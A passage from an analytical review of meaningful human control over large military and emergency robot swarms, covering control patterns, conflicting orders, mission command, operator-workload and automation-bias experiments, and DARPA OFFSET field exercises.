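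**Prior control by one person** takes no more work for a hundred robots than for five, but it requires what the 2025 paper calls anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine every morally important situation that may come up. The paper's example is a drone whose planned route avoids a village's sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession that the planner did not foresee and nobody left instructions for, control may be lost.

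The more robots a team has, the more likely it is that at least one will run into something the planner did not foresee, such as a funeral. If each robot independently has a 1% chance of such an encounter, the chance that at least one robot has one is about 5% in a team of five and 63% in a team of a hundred. A plan that was good enough for the small team will therefore probably fail somewhere in the large one, even though the planning is no worse.

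Militaries can compensate by making the task more predictable. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a particular type of radar and then attacks it, can search for only two hours, so its user has to predict only two hours ahead. Crews let Goalkeeper, a naval gun mentioned in the Dutch chapter, fire by itself only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. Prior control alone could be enough for a hundred robots under restrictions like these, but it would not be enough in a town full of injured people.

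**Prior plus last-moment control** reduces the load on both planner and operator, because the planner need not foresee everything and the operator sees only what the plan left open. If limits set in advance settled 90% of the 120 moral questions an hour in the queueing example, 12 an hour would remain. If each took a minute, one person could answer them with a mean wait of 15 seconds. But the remaining questions are probably harder, since the planners could not settle them. If each took four minutes, one person would be busy 80% of the time and the mean wait would be 16 minutes. Adding a second person would cut the mean wait to about 46 seconds.

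This pattern therefore still works in the enlarged team, provided the army keeps enough people free for the hard cases rather than basing their number on the easy ones. It also needs a working radio link at the decisive moment. Without one, the robot has only the limits set earlier, and someone must already have decided whether it should wait, withdraw or carry on.

Constant watching is the weakest point of human takeover, and moral flagging removes the need for it. Van Diggelen and colleagues call flagging a light form of moral agency, because the software only has to recognise a moral problem, not solve it. Small error rates still add up across many robots. Suppose each of 100 robots encounters 60 situations an hour, and 2% of these raise a moral question. If the software recognises 90% of the moral questions and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, people would receive 402 alerts an hour,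 294 of them false. At a minute each, the alerts would keep almost seven people busy. The software would also miss 12 moral questions an hour. With five robots, the same software would produce about 20 alerts an hour and miss one moral question every 100 minutes.

Flagging might help most when combined with limits set in advance, which would still apply in some situations the software misses. Flagging alone leaves the enlarged team with a steady number of moral decisions that no person knows about.

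### When two people's limits conflict

When several people exercise prior control over the same robots, their orders can have a harmful combined effect that a single planner could more easily avoid. Suppose that, in TNO's Maresland scenario, the rescue team and the intelligence team share their robots in the wrecked block of flats. Out of respect for the residents, the leader of the rescue team orders every robot to announce itself through its loudspeaker before it enters an occupied flat. The intelligence officer orders silence on the fourth floor, where a suspect lives. Each order is reasonable, but together they keep all the robots out of every occupied flat on that floor, including one where a resident lies injured. TNO's definition of a moral decision includes inaction, so leaving him there counts as one even though nobody chose to do it.

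A robot can obey two prohibitions by staying outside, but it may be unable to obey both orders if one is a duty. For example, the rescue leader might order robots to stay with any victim they find until a medic arrives, and the intelligence officer might order them to leave the floor as soon as the suspect appears. If the suspect comes home while a robot is with a victim, the robot must break one of the orders. Its software then settles a conflict between two people's values, which is what prior control was supposed to prevent.

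The number of possible conflicts rises quickly with the number of planners. If three people write five limits each, there are 105 pairs of limits to compare, and if 30 people do, there are 11,175. A computer can compare that many quickly, but most of these limits conflict only in particular circumstances, such as when a victim and a suspect are on the same floor, and somebody has to think of those circumstances.

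An agreed order of priority would resolve many of the conflicts, for example if saving a life came before secrecy, or if the senior officer's limit always overrode the other. Armies have long experience with such rules. But somebody must also tell the officer whose limit was overridden, or she will go on believing that the robots are following it. The 2025 paper concludes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as the people in control become more numerous and more diverse. In this example, the difficulty arises more because nobody had the job of reading both sets of limits together than because of the number of people.

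### One agent or many

With swarms, it may also be unclear what a limit or an order applies to. In 2019, Verbruggen named four obstacles to human control over military swarms: operators' mental load, the unpredictability of certain swarms, design choices in interfaces and controls, and communications interrupted by the surroundings or by the equipment's limits. According to the abstract of her paper given by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, all four create tactical risks and make escalation and violations of the laws of war more likely, and EU-funded research programmes should address them.

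Only some of these problems come from the size of the swarm. An operator with a bad interface can fail to control even five robots, and a few robots that react to one another can behave in ways she doesn't expect. A larger swarm may spread beyond radio range or have too much data to send, but jamming can also cut off a small one. The mental demands on the operator depend most directly on the number of robots, but even these need not rise if she can command the whole swarm as a unit.

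Whether she can depends on whether the swarm is one agent or many. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, considers this question for the army's "hyper-teaming" project, which combines air and ground robots for surveillance. Its example is a swarm of drones that maps a large area, each covering one section. If a drone drops out and leaves a hole in the map, it makes sense to regard the drones as many agents, each with its own goal. If the others share out the missing section, the same drones behave more like one agent with one goal.

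A swarm that reorganises itself can undo prior control without any fault in its software, which affects where planners should put their limits. Suppose drone 7 has orders to stay high because its section includes a shrine. When drone 7 breaks down, neighbouring drones take over the section but not the order, and fly low over the shrine. The limit would still have applied if the planner had attached it to the place instead of the drone.

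If a swarm of 50 armed drones strikes ten places with different surroundings, there are ten situations to judge, even if engineers count the swarm as one agent. An army might also argue that one agent needs only one approval, but counting the drones as one does not make the people below any safer. Article 36 asked for a human act for each attack, and the TNO definition concerns decisions that affect human values.

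The Australian article names three things that get harder as teams grow: judging how much risk is acceptable, making human decisions quickly enough for the machines, and keeping communication in order. If one robot delivers its data after 10 minutes and another after 30, for example, the combined picture may be useless. The article offers five guidelines:

- **Agency:** establish whether the swarm acts as one agent or many.
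- **Goals:** define local and overall goals, and monitor whether the team reaches them.
- **Information:** identify the information on which safety depends, and decide how to check it in time.
- **Communication:** lay down who communicates with whom, and how.
- **Interdependencies:** map which members depend on which others, and guard the critical points.

These precautions are sensible, and all of them are organisational. The last is feasible only if engineers first restrict which machines may exchange data. The article presents no trial in which a team with the guidelines outperformed one without them.

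The article also leaves out most of what makes control meaningful. Its guidelines revise an older set for human-machine teams, replacing "ethics" with "information" and "trust" with "interdependencies". The article treats both ethics and trust as outside its scope. It advises making every goal measurable, so that the team either has or has not achieved it. This is good advice for making a map, but it does not help someone who has to weigh a resident's privacy against the safety of the neighbourhood. A swarm could meet every measurable goal and still get that judgement wrong.

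### From control to command

Generals have always led more people than they could watch. Hepworth and colleagues take this as their model and propose to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They base it on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to get there. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has made it the alliance's overarching philosophy of command. (S. K. Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for something closer to prior control, instructions modelled on the directives that patients write about their future medical care.)

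Hepworth and colleagues argue against control mainly on practical grounds. They cite the familiar problems of jammed radio links and events that move too fast for a person. They also point out that armies already assign responsibility through command, in which an officer answers for a unit without controlling each member. They present their proposal as a responsible way to scale up military AI.

They illustrate it with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that runs partly under trees. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the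 track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour. The commander hears of it halfway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the disciplined initiative that a commander would want from a human driver. It looks different under the TNO definition, because the vehicle's software weighed a wounded man's time against the risk of detection after passing the point at which the commander had asked to be contacted. If the order had said "if you can't reach me, accept up to 10%", the software would only have carried out a human decision, which would have been ordinary prior control. Command therefore adds something to prior control only where the machine has to interpret what the commander would have wanted, and in those cases the machine takes part in the moral decision.

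When the subordinate is a person, commanders accept this because they and their subordinates share training, experience and an understanding of what the mission is for. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, since a machine cannot trust anyone. They also write that researchers have measured the human side of shared understanding, but that nobody has yet defined, formalised or measured the machine side. An earlier author had answered "yes and no" to whether machines can meet the principle of shared understanding. Yet Hepworth and colleagues raise this to "yes", with the qualification "functional confidence". They point to recent advances in AI, but their detailed support is the story of the vehicle, which they wrote themselves.

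*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) lists typical weaknesses of machines, including a lack of understanding of the world and an inability to say "I don't know". Better AI may well overcome many of these weaknesses, but it would not answer the objection about accountability. International law, as Bode stresses, is built around human responsibility, and it needs human beings to address. The prospect of having to justify himself in court can deter a driver from exceeding his orders, but it cannot deter a driverless vehicle.

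Supporters of command can reply that the commander remains accountable, as officers do for every weapon they use. This works as long as the commander can foresee roughly how the machine will use its freedom, as the tracing condition requires. Hepworth and colleagues therefore want realistic joint training, and in their story experts have tested and certified the vehicle beforehand. But the more initiative a machine has, the less its commander can foresee. The 2025 paper on design patterns put human-machine teaming at the top of its scale and concluded that meaningful human control on this basis was not yet feasible. Hussein Abbass is an author of both papers.

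The story also involves only one commander and one vehicle. Before it leaves, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander. If that takes a minute, 100 vehicles would need an hour and 40 minutes. Hepworth and colleagues allow for this by letting a machine split up its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. Suppose an order passes through three handovers before it reaches each of 100 robots, and each handover preserves a limit 98% of the time. On average, about six robots would then act on a distorted limit. The errors would be clustered, because a mistake in the first handover would reach all 100 robots. Human chains of command distort orders too, but a sergeant who receives a strange order may recognise that the general can't have meant it. Whether a machine would understand enough to do the same is still an open question.

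### Responsibility lost between levels

Longo argues that much of the trouble starts outside the team. His report, from the Dutch research project STEADFAST on swarms for soldiers and emergency services, reviews literature rather than studying actual missions. It distinguishes three levels: the interface that the operator uses, the organisation around it, and society's assumptions about what a crisis is and what it justifies. He finds that responsibility tends to disappear "at the joints", where a choice made at one level becomes a fixed condition at the next.

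One of his two main examples is remote triage, in which a drone examines casualties from the air to establish who needs help first. The measurements are poor. In one study he cites, heart-rate estimates were off by 14 beats a minute overall, and a third of the recordings gave no result. The operator's screen reduces these measurements to a category and a confidence score. The rescue organisation then builds its procedure around the screen, so its log records that the operator approved the category but not how uncertain it was. This puts her in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for the errors of a system she only partly controls. In time, the public may assume that the people who need rescuing are those the swarm can see, and overlook those under the rubble.

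In Longo's view, fixing one level is not enough. A better display does little good if the log still stores only approvals, and improving the log does not help people the drones never detected. A single drone with a confidence score could start the same process, but its operator can still look at the video and form her own opinion, while an operator with a hundred drones has to rely on the scores.

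His other example is software that estimates an operator's workload from signals such as heart rate and brain activity, and hands some of her tasks to the swarm when she seems overloaded. She may not be able to see why it did so. Longo worries that operators will lose practice with the difficult cases from which people learn to judge. A more immediate danger in a large team is that the operator is most likely to be overloaded when many moral questions arrive together. Unless the designers exempt moral decisions, the software would then take them away from her.

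Longo suggests that organisations write down who is responsible for what, with each person's responsibility in proportion to their real ability and authority. Engineers would answer for showing uncertainty honestly, operators for deciding when to step in, commanders for the objectives and the acceptable risk, and the organisation for training and procedures. In the Maresland example, a particular commander would be responsible under such a list for checking that the two teams' limits were compatible before any robot entered the building.

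## Laboratory experiments with operators and soldiers

A commander can put one named person in charge of each group of robots, but this helps only if that person can keep track of the group as its size changes. Hunt and colleagues tested a small part of this ability in two online studies with a total of 34 people. Each person watched seven-second clips in which simulated drones of four colours flocked across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. The viewer then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

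In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm's size changed by at most two drones between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues could therefore compare how people rated the same swarm size when the previous swarm was smaller, larger or the same size.

After a small decrease, workload tended to stay at or above the usual level for the new size, an effect the researchers call "workload residue". Small increases seemed to help people adjust, since they rated a swarm as no harder, and sometimes easier, when it had grown by two or four drones at a time. Accuracy changed little in either case. When the swarm changed by eight drones or more, both effects on workload disappeared, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases. Several said that jumps in the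 number of drones had made them stressed or panicky. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change shocks operators into a kind of mental reset.

That explanation is uncertain. One of their hypotheses was that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but the differences in the ratings shrank instead. People may also have stayed close to their previous rating, which would produce the same pattern after small changes without any lingering strain. If the strain does linger, an officer who takes two of ten robots away from an overloaded soldier should not expect her to recover at once.

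Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add robots a few at a time and use larger changes to clear the residue. A large increase would be risky, though, given what it did to accuracy. The task was also very different from a military one, because people only watched and had nothing to decide. The researchers note that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

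### One button for fifteen robots

In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 people, all under 30, took turns sitting beside an arena of 2.2 by 1.6 metres and trying to stop small, real wheeled robots from leaving it. The robots wandered at random, and the only control was a button that made all the moving robots turn on the spot. In each trial, between 1 and 15 of the 15 robots moved and the rest stood still. Trials lasted one, three or five minutes.

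People found the task more difficult and felt more agitated when more robots moved, although the command was the same for one robot as for fifteen. Deciding whether to give a scale-invariant command can therefore get harder as the number of robots grows, even if giving it takes no more effort. People had to pick out the moving robots and notice which one was about to cross the line. Pressing the button to save that robot also turned all the others, some perhaps towards the edge.

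With a single robot, people also felt that time passed more slowly and felt less absorbed in the task than with several. Neither feeling changed reliably between 3 and 15 robots. An operator who feels absorbed may be coping well or may have stopped noticing everything else, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Its published results are all ratings and do not include how many robots escaped. Kaduk and colleagues suggest that fatigue made large groups especially hard in the five-minute trials. Those trials did feel harder overall, but the extra difficulty for large groups was not statistically significant.

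### Sharing robots by mental load

If one person has too many robots, a colleague can take some of them. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that makes such transfers and reports a test of it with 32 people on a video surveillance task.

The software estimates each person's mental load in two ways, from a questionnaire and from body signals and behaviour. It uses each estimate to predict performance according to the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology, which says that people perform worse when they have too little or too much to do. It then averages the two predictions, so that neither a broken sensor nor a person who exaggerates their strain to get less work can determine the result alone. An algorithm that learned by trial and error in simulation then looks for the division of work that gives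 the best team performance.

Jo and colleagues found it important to combine both kinds of measurement and to ask people for their consent before moving work between them. Consent would also reduce confusion over handovers, since a soldier who has just agreed to take a robot knows it is hers.

The model of the person is the weak part, because it assumes that someone's load changes immediately by the amount of work added or removed. Hunt and colleagues' results suggest that some of the load stays after a small reduction. The measurements are also hard to transfer from one person to another. In *Using Physiological Information to Classify Task Difficulty in Human-Swarm Interaction*, Distefano, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) recorded the brain activity of students who commanded six platoons of simulated drones and ground vehicles. Their best software identified which of three difficulty levels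 a student was playing with 84% accuracy when it had learned from every student's data. For a student whose data it had never seen, the best accuracy was 50%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Briefly calibrating the software to each person might help it measure their load. *Classifying Subjective Time Perception in a Multi-robot Control Scenario Using Eye-tracking Information* (Aust, Kaduk and Hamann, 2025) used the same robot-herding task as Kaduk and colleagues, and found that 30 seconds of a person's eye-movement data could improve the software's estimate of how that person experienced time. But even a perfect measurement of load would not show which tasks involve moral decisions. Software that only balances load could assign control of the robot outside an occupied flat to the soldier who knows least about the people inside.

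### A language model between operator and swarm

Another way to relieve operators is to let them state what they want and leave the planning to software. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, did this for robots responding to an accident at a chemical plant. Their system works in four steps:

1. Image-recognition software finds fires, casualties, leaks and useful equipment in the robots' pictures.
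2. Rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, determine which tasks must follow which. A rule might require that whenever a robot sees a fire, a response eventually follows.
3. A language model breaks each task into steps and offers alternative plans, such as smothering a fire with soil or fetching water.
4. An optimisation program picks a plan and assigns its steps to particular robots.

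The system combines a language model with logic because language models alone tend to put steps in the wrong order or assign robots tasks they cannot do. In simulations with 40 robots, it completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. During one 11-minute mission, a single operator supervised 41 tasks made up of 155 steps.

Chen and colleagues asked 18 volunteers, three of them with professional expertise, to plan missions both by hand and with the system. The system cut the non-experts' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds and the average number of interventions from 3.5 to 0.8. Workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, fell by 49%. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in "physiological stress", but the reductions they derived from heart rate and skin conductance were only about 11%. The comparison was also with fully manual planning,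 which is a weak baseline for a swarm of this size, so the benefit over simpler automation could be much smaller.

In exchange, the operator has to check the robots' identifications of objects, judge the language model's plans, correct the assignment of robots if necessary, and mark where to search for missing equipment. In the 11-minute mission, the operator made 140 inputs, or one about every five seconds, mostly to identify or verify things in the robots' pictures. Someone who acts that often has little time to weigh one decision against another, although Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse.

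The operator also can't safely skip the checks. When the researchers removed them, the plans matched experts' answers less closely (their quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9), and the number of finished tasks fell from about 98 to 57. Checking also takes knowledge. The non-experts intervened less than the three experts (0.3 times on average, against 1.1) and ended up with somewhat worse plans. An operator may therefore report a low workload partly because she doesn't know what to question, so a drop in workload doesn't by itself mean she has more control.

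The temporal logic can show that a plan obeys the rules about order, but not that the shape in a picture is a casualty or that the rules are right. A rule that a rescue attempt must "eventually" follow also sets no deadline, so a robot that reaches a casualty after he has died can still satisfy it. Speed depends on the optimisation program and the people supervising it.

In a test with real equipment, three operators with tablets ran eight robots for ten minutes in a model plant of 16 by 14 metres. Seven minutes in, a ground robot that was fighting a fire found an injured person, but no robot in its group could perform the rescue. Within seconds, the system assigned the rescue to another operator's group, to follow the fire that group was already fighting. The rescue began 70 seconds after the discovery, although the mission's rules put casualties before fires. Letting the casualty wait was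 a moral decision by the TNO definition. The new order appeared on the second operator's tablet, but the software made that decision unless she considered and accepted the order.

All eight tasks succeeded, and people again reported a much lower workload than with manual control. But the system needs continuous communication between the robots, the tablets and a central computer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this design does not account for jamming.

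### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Most participants in these experiments were civilians, but for their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to the TNO laboratory to experience the Maresland mission in virtual reality. In this mission, the soldiers searched a wrecked block of flats. They walked through the scene on a treadmill, accompanied by a dog-shaped robot similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot. The robot had the abilities that the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years. They did not expect robots to be able to cope with the unexpected as people can by then.

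The researchers prepared five situations: the robot in the soldier's sight, the robot out of sight, a house search that the robot carried out partly by itself, help with sorting casualties by urgency, and a lost radio connection. They left out any software for moral reasoning so that the moral problems would become apparent. They wanted to give the soldiers a feel for working with such a robot before a workshop on values, and to collect their comments on how much control they felt they had.

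Several soldiers said that meaningful human control was important but should not increase their workload, as it would if they had to approve many of the robot's activities. Soldiers also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some found it hard to be sure that a robot in front of them did not belong to the enemy.

Based on these comments, Van Diggelen and colleagues required the next version to limit communication between soldiers and robots and to keep soldiers aware of where each robot is and what it is doing. A small map might meet both requirements for one robot. In a team of 30 soldiers and 100 robots, nearly all the robots would be out of any one soldier's sight, and updates about them would add to the communication that soldiers wanted to limit. The researchers propose more prior control to reduce the number of approvals. This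 would probably work, but a soldier who set the rules before the mission still would not know what an unseen robot was doing.

A week later, the soldiers came back for the workshop. They went through the scenario step by step, named the values at stake and discussed which should come first. The researchers arranged the results in a map with three layers:

| Layer | Values the soldiers named | Points they raised |
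|---|---|---|
| Mission | Justice, peace, safety, health, privacy, good relations with residents, speed, care | One would always put care before speed |
| Robot | Effectiveness, accuracy, reliability, transparency | Robots should assist, and people should stay responsible |
| Working together | Trust, knowledge, agency, training, accountability | Trust grows slowly and can vanish quickly |

Much of the discussion was about conflicts between these values, such as the one between residents' safety and the soldiers' own. One participant remarked that troops who wanted to avoid all risk might as well have stayed at home. The soldiers expected robots to find victims, measure heart rates and notice blood, but they thought that human perception and judgement would remain critical in deciding whom to treat first. They pointed out that the robot's eyes are only 70 centimetres above the ground, so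 it could miss a victim whom a standing person would see.

Soldiers also commented from operational experience that an unarmed robot cannot arrest anyone, that an enemy who spots one knows soldiers are close behind, and that it might be too noisy for covert work. Missions rarely go to plan, so soldiers wanted robots to carry prepared instructions for likely deviations. In response to the concerns about arrests and detection, van Diggelen and colleagues considered requiring robots to stay near people. This would make real-time control easier, but it would remove much of the reason for having 100 robots, which is to cover places that soldiers cannot.

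The study is valuable because the people who would have to exercise the control described what they needed. But it did not compare arrangements or vary the number of robots, and the chapter does not give how many soldiers held each view. It also recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which may differ from the control they actually had. Elsewhere in the chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues list two further measures: whether people have the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well, and whether they later find the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

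### Deference to machine advice

A soldier who is tired of giving approvals may start to accept whatever the machine proposes, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments have found evidence of both.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify enemy fighters and civilians in a simulation that left them unsure of what they had seen. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Its disagreement was random, yet people reversed their identifications in response. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

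A far larger experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggested the opposite. Researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military had used to choose targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. One of the researchers wrote in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no automation bias, but warned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

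*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the American military academy West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to check the advice themselves.

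Across all of those easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill, and knowledge and views of AI. Cadets also changed their minds almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Among the civilians, this made virtually no difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they cannot prove it. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, in 2022, when AI was less familiar.

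Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, but this figure is doubtful. They counted 516 rounds for the cadets. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer did not reject the advice.

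These results may differ because people defer more when they have no means of checking the advice they receive. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had little besides an uncertain impression to set against the robot's opinion, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and the Israeli personnel had a description of the strike and its likely harm. The kind of question probably matters too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, people with a robot adviser often doubted that it understood morality at all. One called it useful for intelligence but not for advice.

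None of these experiments tested whether people defer more as the number of robots or recommendations grows, so the evidence on that is indirect. More recommendations leave less time and effort for each one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. The findings on time pressure are mixed. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI output from faulty output, and an experiment in which AI help improved military analysts' assessments under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites experiments in which people relied more on automation when short of time and others in which they relied on it less.

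Too many messages can also make people miss advice. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents software that suggests actions to one person supervising several simulated search drones. In a preliminary experiment, the drones' alerts appeared in one tab and the software's advice in another. Operators felt pressed to answer the alerts and often missed important advice. The researchers then put alerts and advice in a single list, using different colours, and in their main experiments the advice improved the team's performance.

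Their drones can also end up making decisions when the operator is too busy to make them. When a drone has fairly high confidence that it has found a person, it stops and waits for the operator's judgement. When its confidence is lower, it sends her an alert that expires, and it takes a closer look. If its confidence is still too low after that, it dismisses the sighting and moves on. An operator with two drones may manage to look at most of these uncertain sightings, but with twenty she would probably miss many, and the drones would leave some possible victims behind without any human decision. In these cases she would have missed the alert rather than deferred to bad advice.

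Even if people defer at the same rate, a larger network produces more errors. Suppose that 100 robots together make 120 recommendations an hour and 5% are wrong. At the cadets' rate of 8%, people would follow a wrong recommendation about once every two hours, and at the civilians' rate of 18%, about once an hour. With ten times as many robots, they would follow about five and eleven an hour. The Carnegie Endowment essay separates the scale and speed at which such systems generate targets from the question of how people respond to each recommendation. An army whose officers examine every proposal sceptically may still attack many more targets than before.

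### Limits of the experiments

Almost none of the experiments combined many robots with grave moral decisions. Hunt's and Kaduk's participants handled up to 24 and 15 robots respectively but faced no moral questions. Chen's operators dealt with casualties, but the researchers scored their plans for quality and speed and did not ask whether anyone had weighed one casualty against another. The Israeli personnel and the cadets made or imagined life-and-death judgements but did not supervise a swarm. The experiments therefore cannot show how well a person makes moral decisions while trying to keep track of 100 robots.

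The robot experiments were also small. A test with 18 people can be large enough to show that 15 robots feel harder to handle than one, but not to rule out a dangerous mistake. If none of the 18 made a particular mistake, up to 15% of people could still make it, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of eight soldiers made it, the share could be as high as 31%.

Using civilians could bias the results in either direction. The cadets' lower rate of following bad advice suggests that experiments with civilians may exaggerate automation bias among soldiers. But the cadets were students in their early twenties who took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. An experienced sergeant might do better than they did, but might do worse after two nights without sleep.

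Short tasks can also make operators look better or worse than they would be in practice. With training, Chen's volunteers went from completing 59% of their tasks to completing 88%, so a first attempt may understate what a trained operator can do. But seven-second clips and 11-minute missions are too short to show the gradual loss of skill and attention that Tsamados and colleagues describe in people who rarely have to act.

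Finally, nobody's life depended on the answers. The Israeli personnel trusted the machine less when an imagined strike would do more harm, which suggests that stakes affect judgement even in hypothetical cases. In combat, fear for their own unit or pressure from a superior might make them more or less cautious, but it would be unethical to test this by putting lives at risk in an experiment.

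## Field exercises with 100 robots and more

None of these laboratory experiments had one person supervise 100 real robots. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in a programme called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which aimed at swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots for operations in towns. Two teams of contractors each built a complete system. Between 2018 and 2021 they took these to a series of exercises, most of them in mock towns where American soldiers practise urban fighting.

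Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, led the team that developed a system called CCAST. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that its fleet grew from at most 85 vehicles at the third exercise to 110 at the fourth and 183 at the last, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The fifth exercise did not take place because of the pandemic. The final fleet had 44 ground robots and 139 drones, all commercial models costing between $750 and $3,900 each. Northrop Grumman, another defence company, built a system called RISE and brought 274 vehicles to Fort Campbell. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that a single user controlled 174 of them, 90 on the ground and 84 in the air.

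Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but the figure of 100 needs qualifying. On 16 November, one of their best-documented days, the team set out 91 vehicles, of which 74 took part. The commander's total reached 103 only because the team later added 30 virtual robots, which existed in software but looked much the same as real ones on the commander's display. The virtual robots also needed orders, but they carried out every order and never got in each other's way. The 103 also counts all the robots used over a two-hour shift. A drone's battery lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so fewer robots were active at any one time.

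### Choosing a play

CCAST's swarm commander worked in a closed room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Both teams called their orders "tactics". A commander picked a prepared tactic, adjusted it if necessary and left the vehicles to carry it out.

To search the outside of a building, for example, the commander pointed at it and chose "Surveil". A central program, the dispatcher, then picked the nearest suitable drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone planned its own route, came down to look at its part of the building, and flew back to its starting point. A drone whose battery ran low on the way could pass the job to another. The commander could also choose the vehicles one by one, which gave more control but took much longer.

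Many of the orders came from a mission plan that the team had written beforehand, which was a form of prior control. The plan had several phases, and the commander started each by pressing a virtual red button. On 16 November, the first phase started eight tactics at once, each covering several buildings. One commander described these moments as little work but a lot of anxiety, because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". The interface also gave the commander no real way to amend the plan during the mission. When the robots found something unexpected, the commander had to use real-time control, issuing new tactics on top of the plan.

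RISE's operator drew gestures on a map instead. The robots then bid for each job based on their distance from it, battery level and condition, and a central program assigned the jobs.

Neither system ran on one person's work alone. Taranta and colleagues divided their crew into five roles, each with about as much responsibility as they had found one person could handle:

- The swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan, but gave the robots no direct orders.
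- The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics.
- The health engineer watched the network and dealt with faulty robots.
- The field operations officer organised launches, recovery, repairs and safety.
- Eight or nine field support staff did the physical work.

Together with a network engineer, that makes 13 or 14 people for the 174 vehicles, or roughly 13 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the technology matures. Better batteries alone would help a great deal, because a crew keeping 100 drones in the air on 15-minute batteries would have to change 400 batteries an hour. But the operator, the commander and the health engineer share the mental work, so RISE's ratio of more than 150 robots to one operator does not mean that one person kept track of everything. CCAST's commander likewise had a colleague who decided on many of the tactics and passed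 them on.

### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues collected data from CCAST's two commanders during 12 shifts. Both were between 30 and 40 years old, had been helping to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours every week. The results therefore show what experts could do with a tool they had helped build. An ordinary soldier might need a lot of training to match them.

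About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate mental, visual, auditory, speech and physical load, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Software used these signals to estimate overall workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

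The estimates reached that threshold 377 times out of 12,181 (3.1%). The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates. That is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts.

The figure is only a rough estimate. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed value for visual load, taken from a model of a person supervising a single large drone. Commander 1 considered visual load the largest part of the job, but the estimates leave out its peaks. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled the gaps with random values within a realistic range. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which made their physical load look higher than it was.

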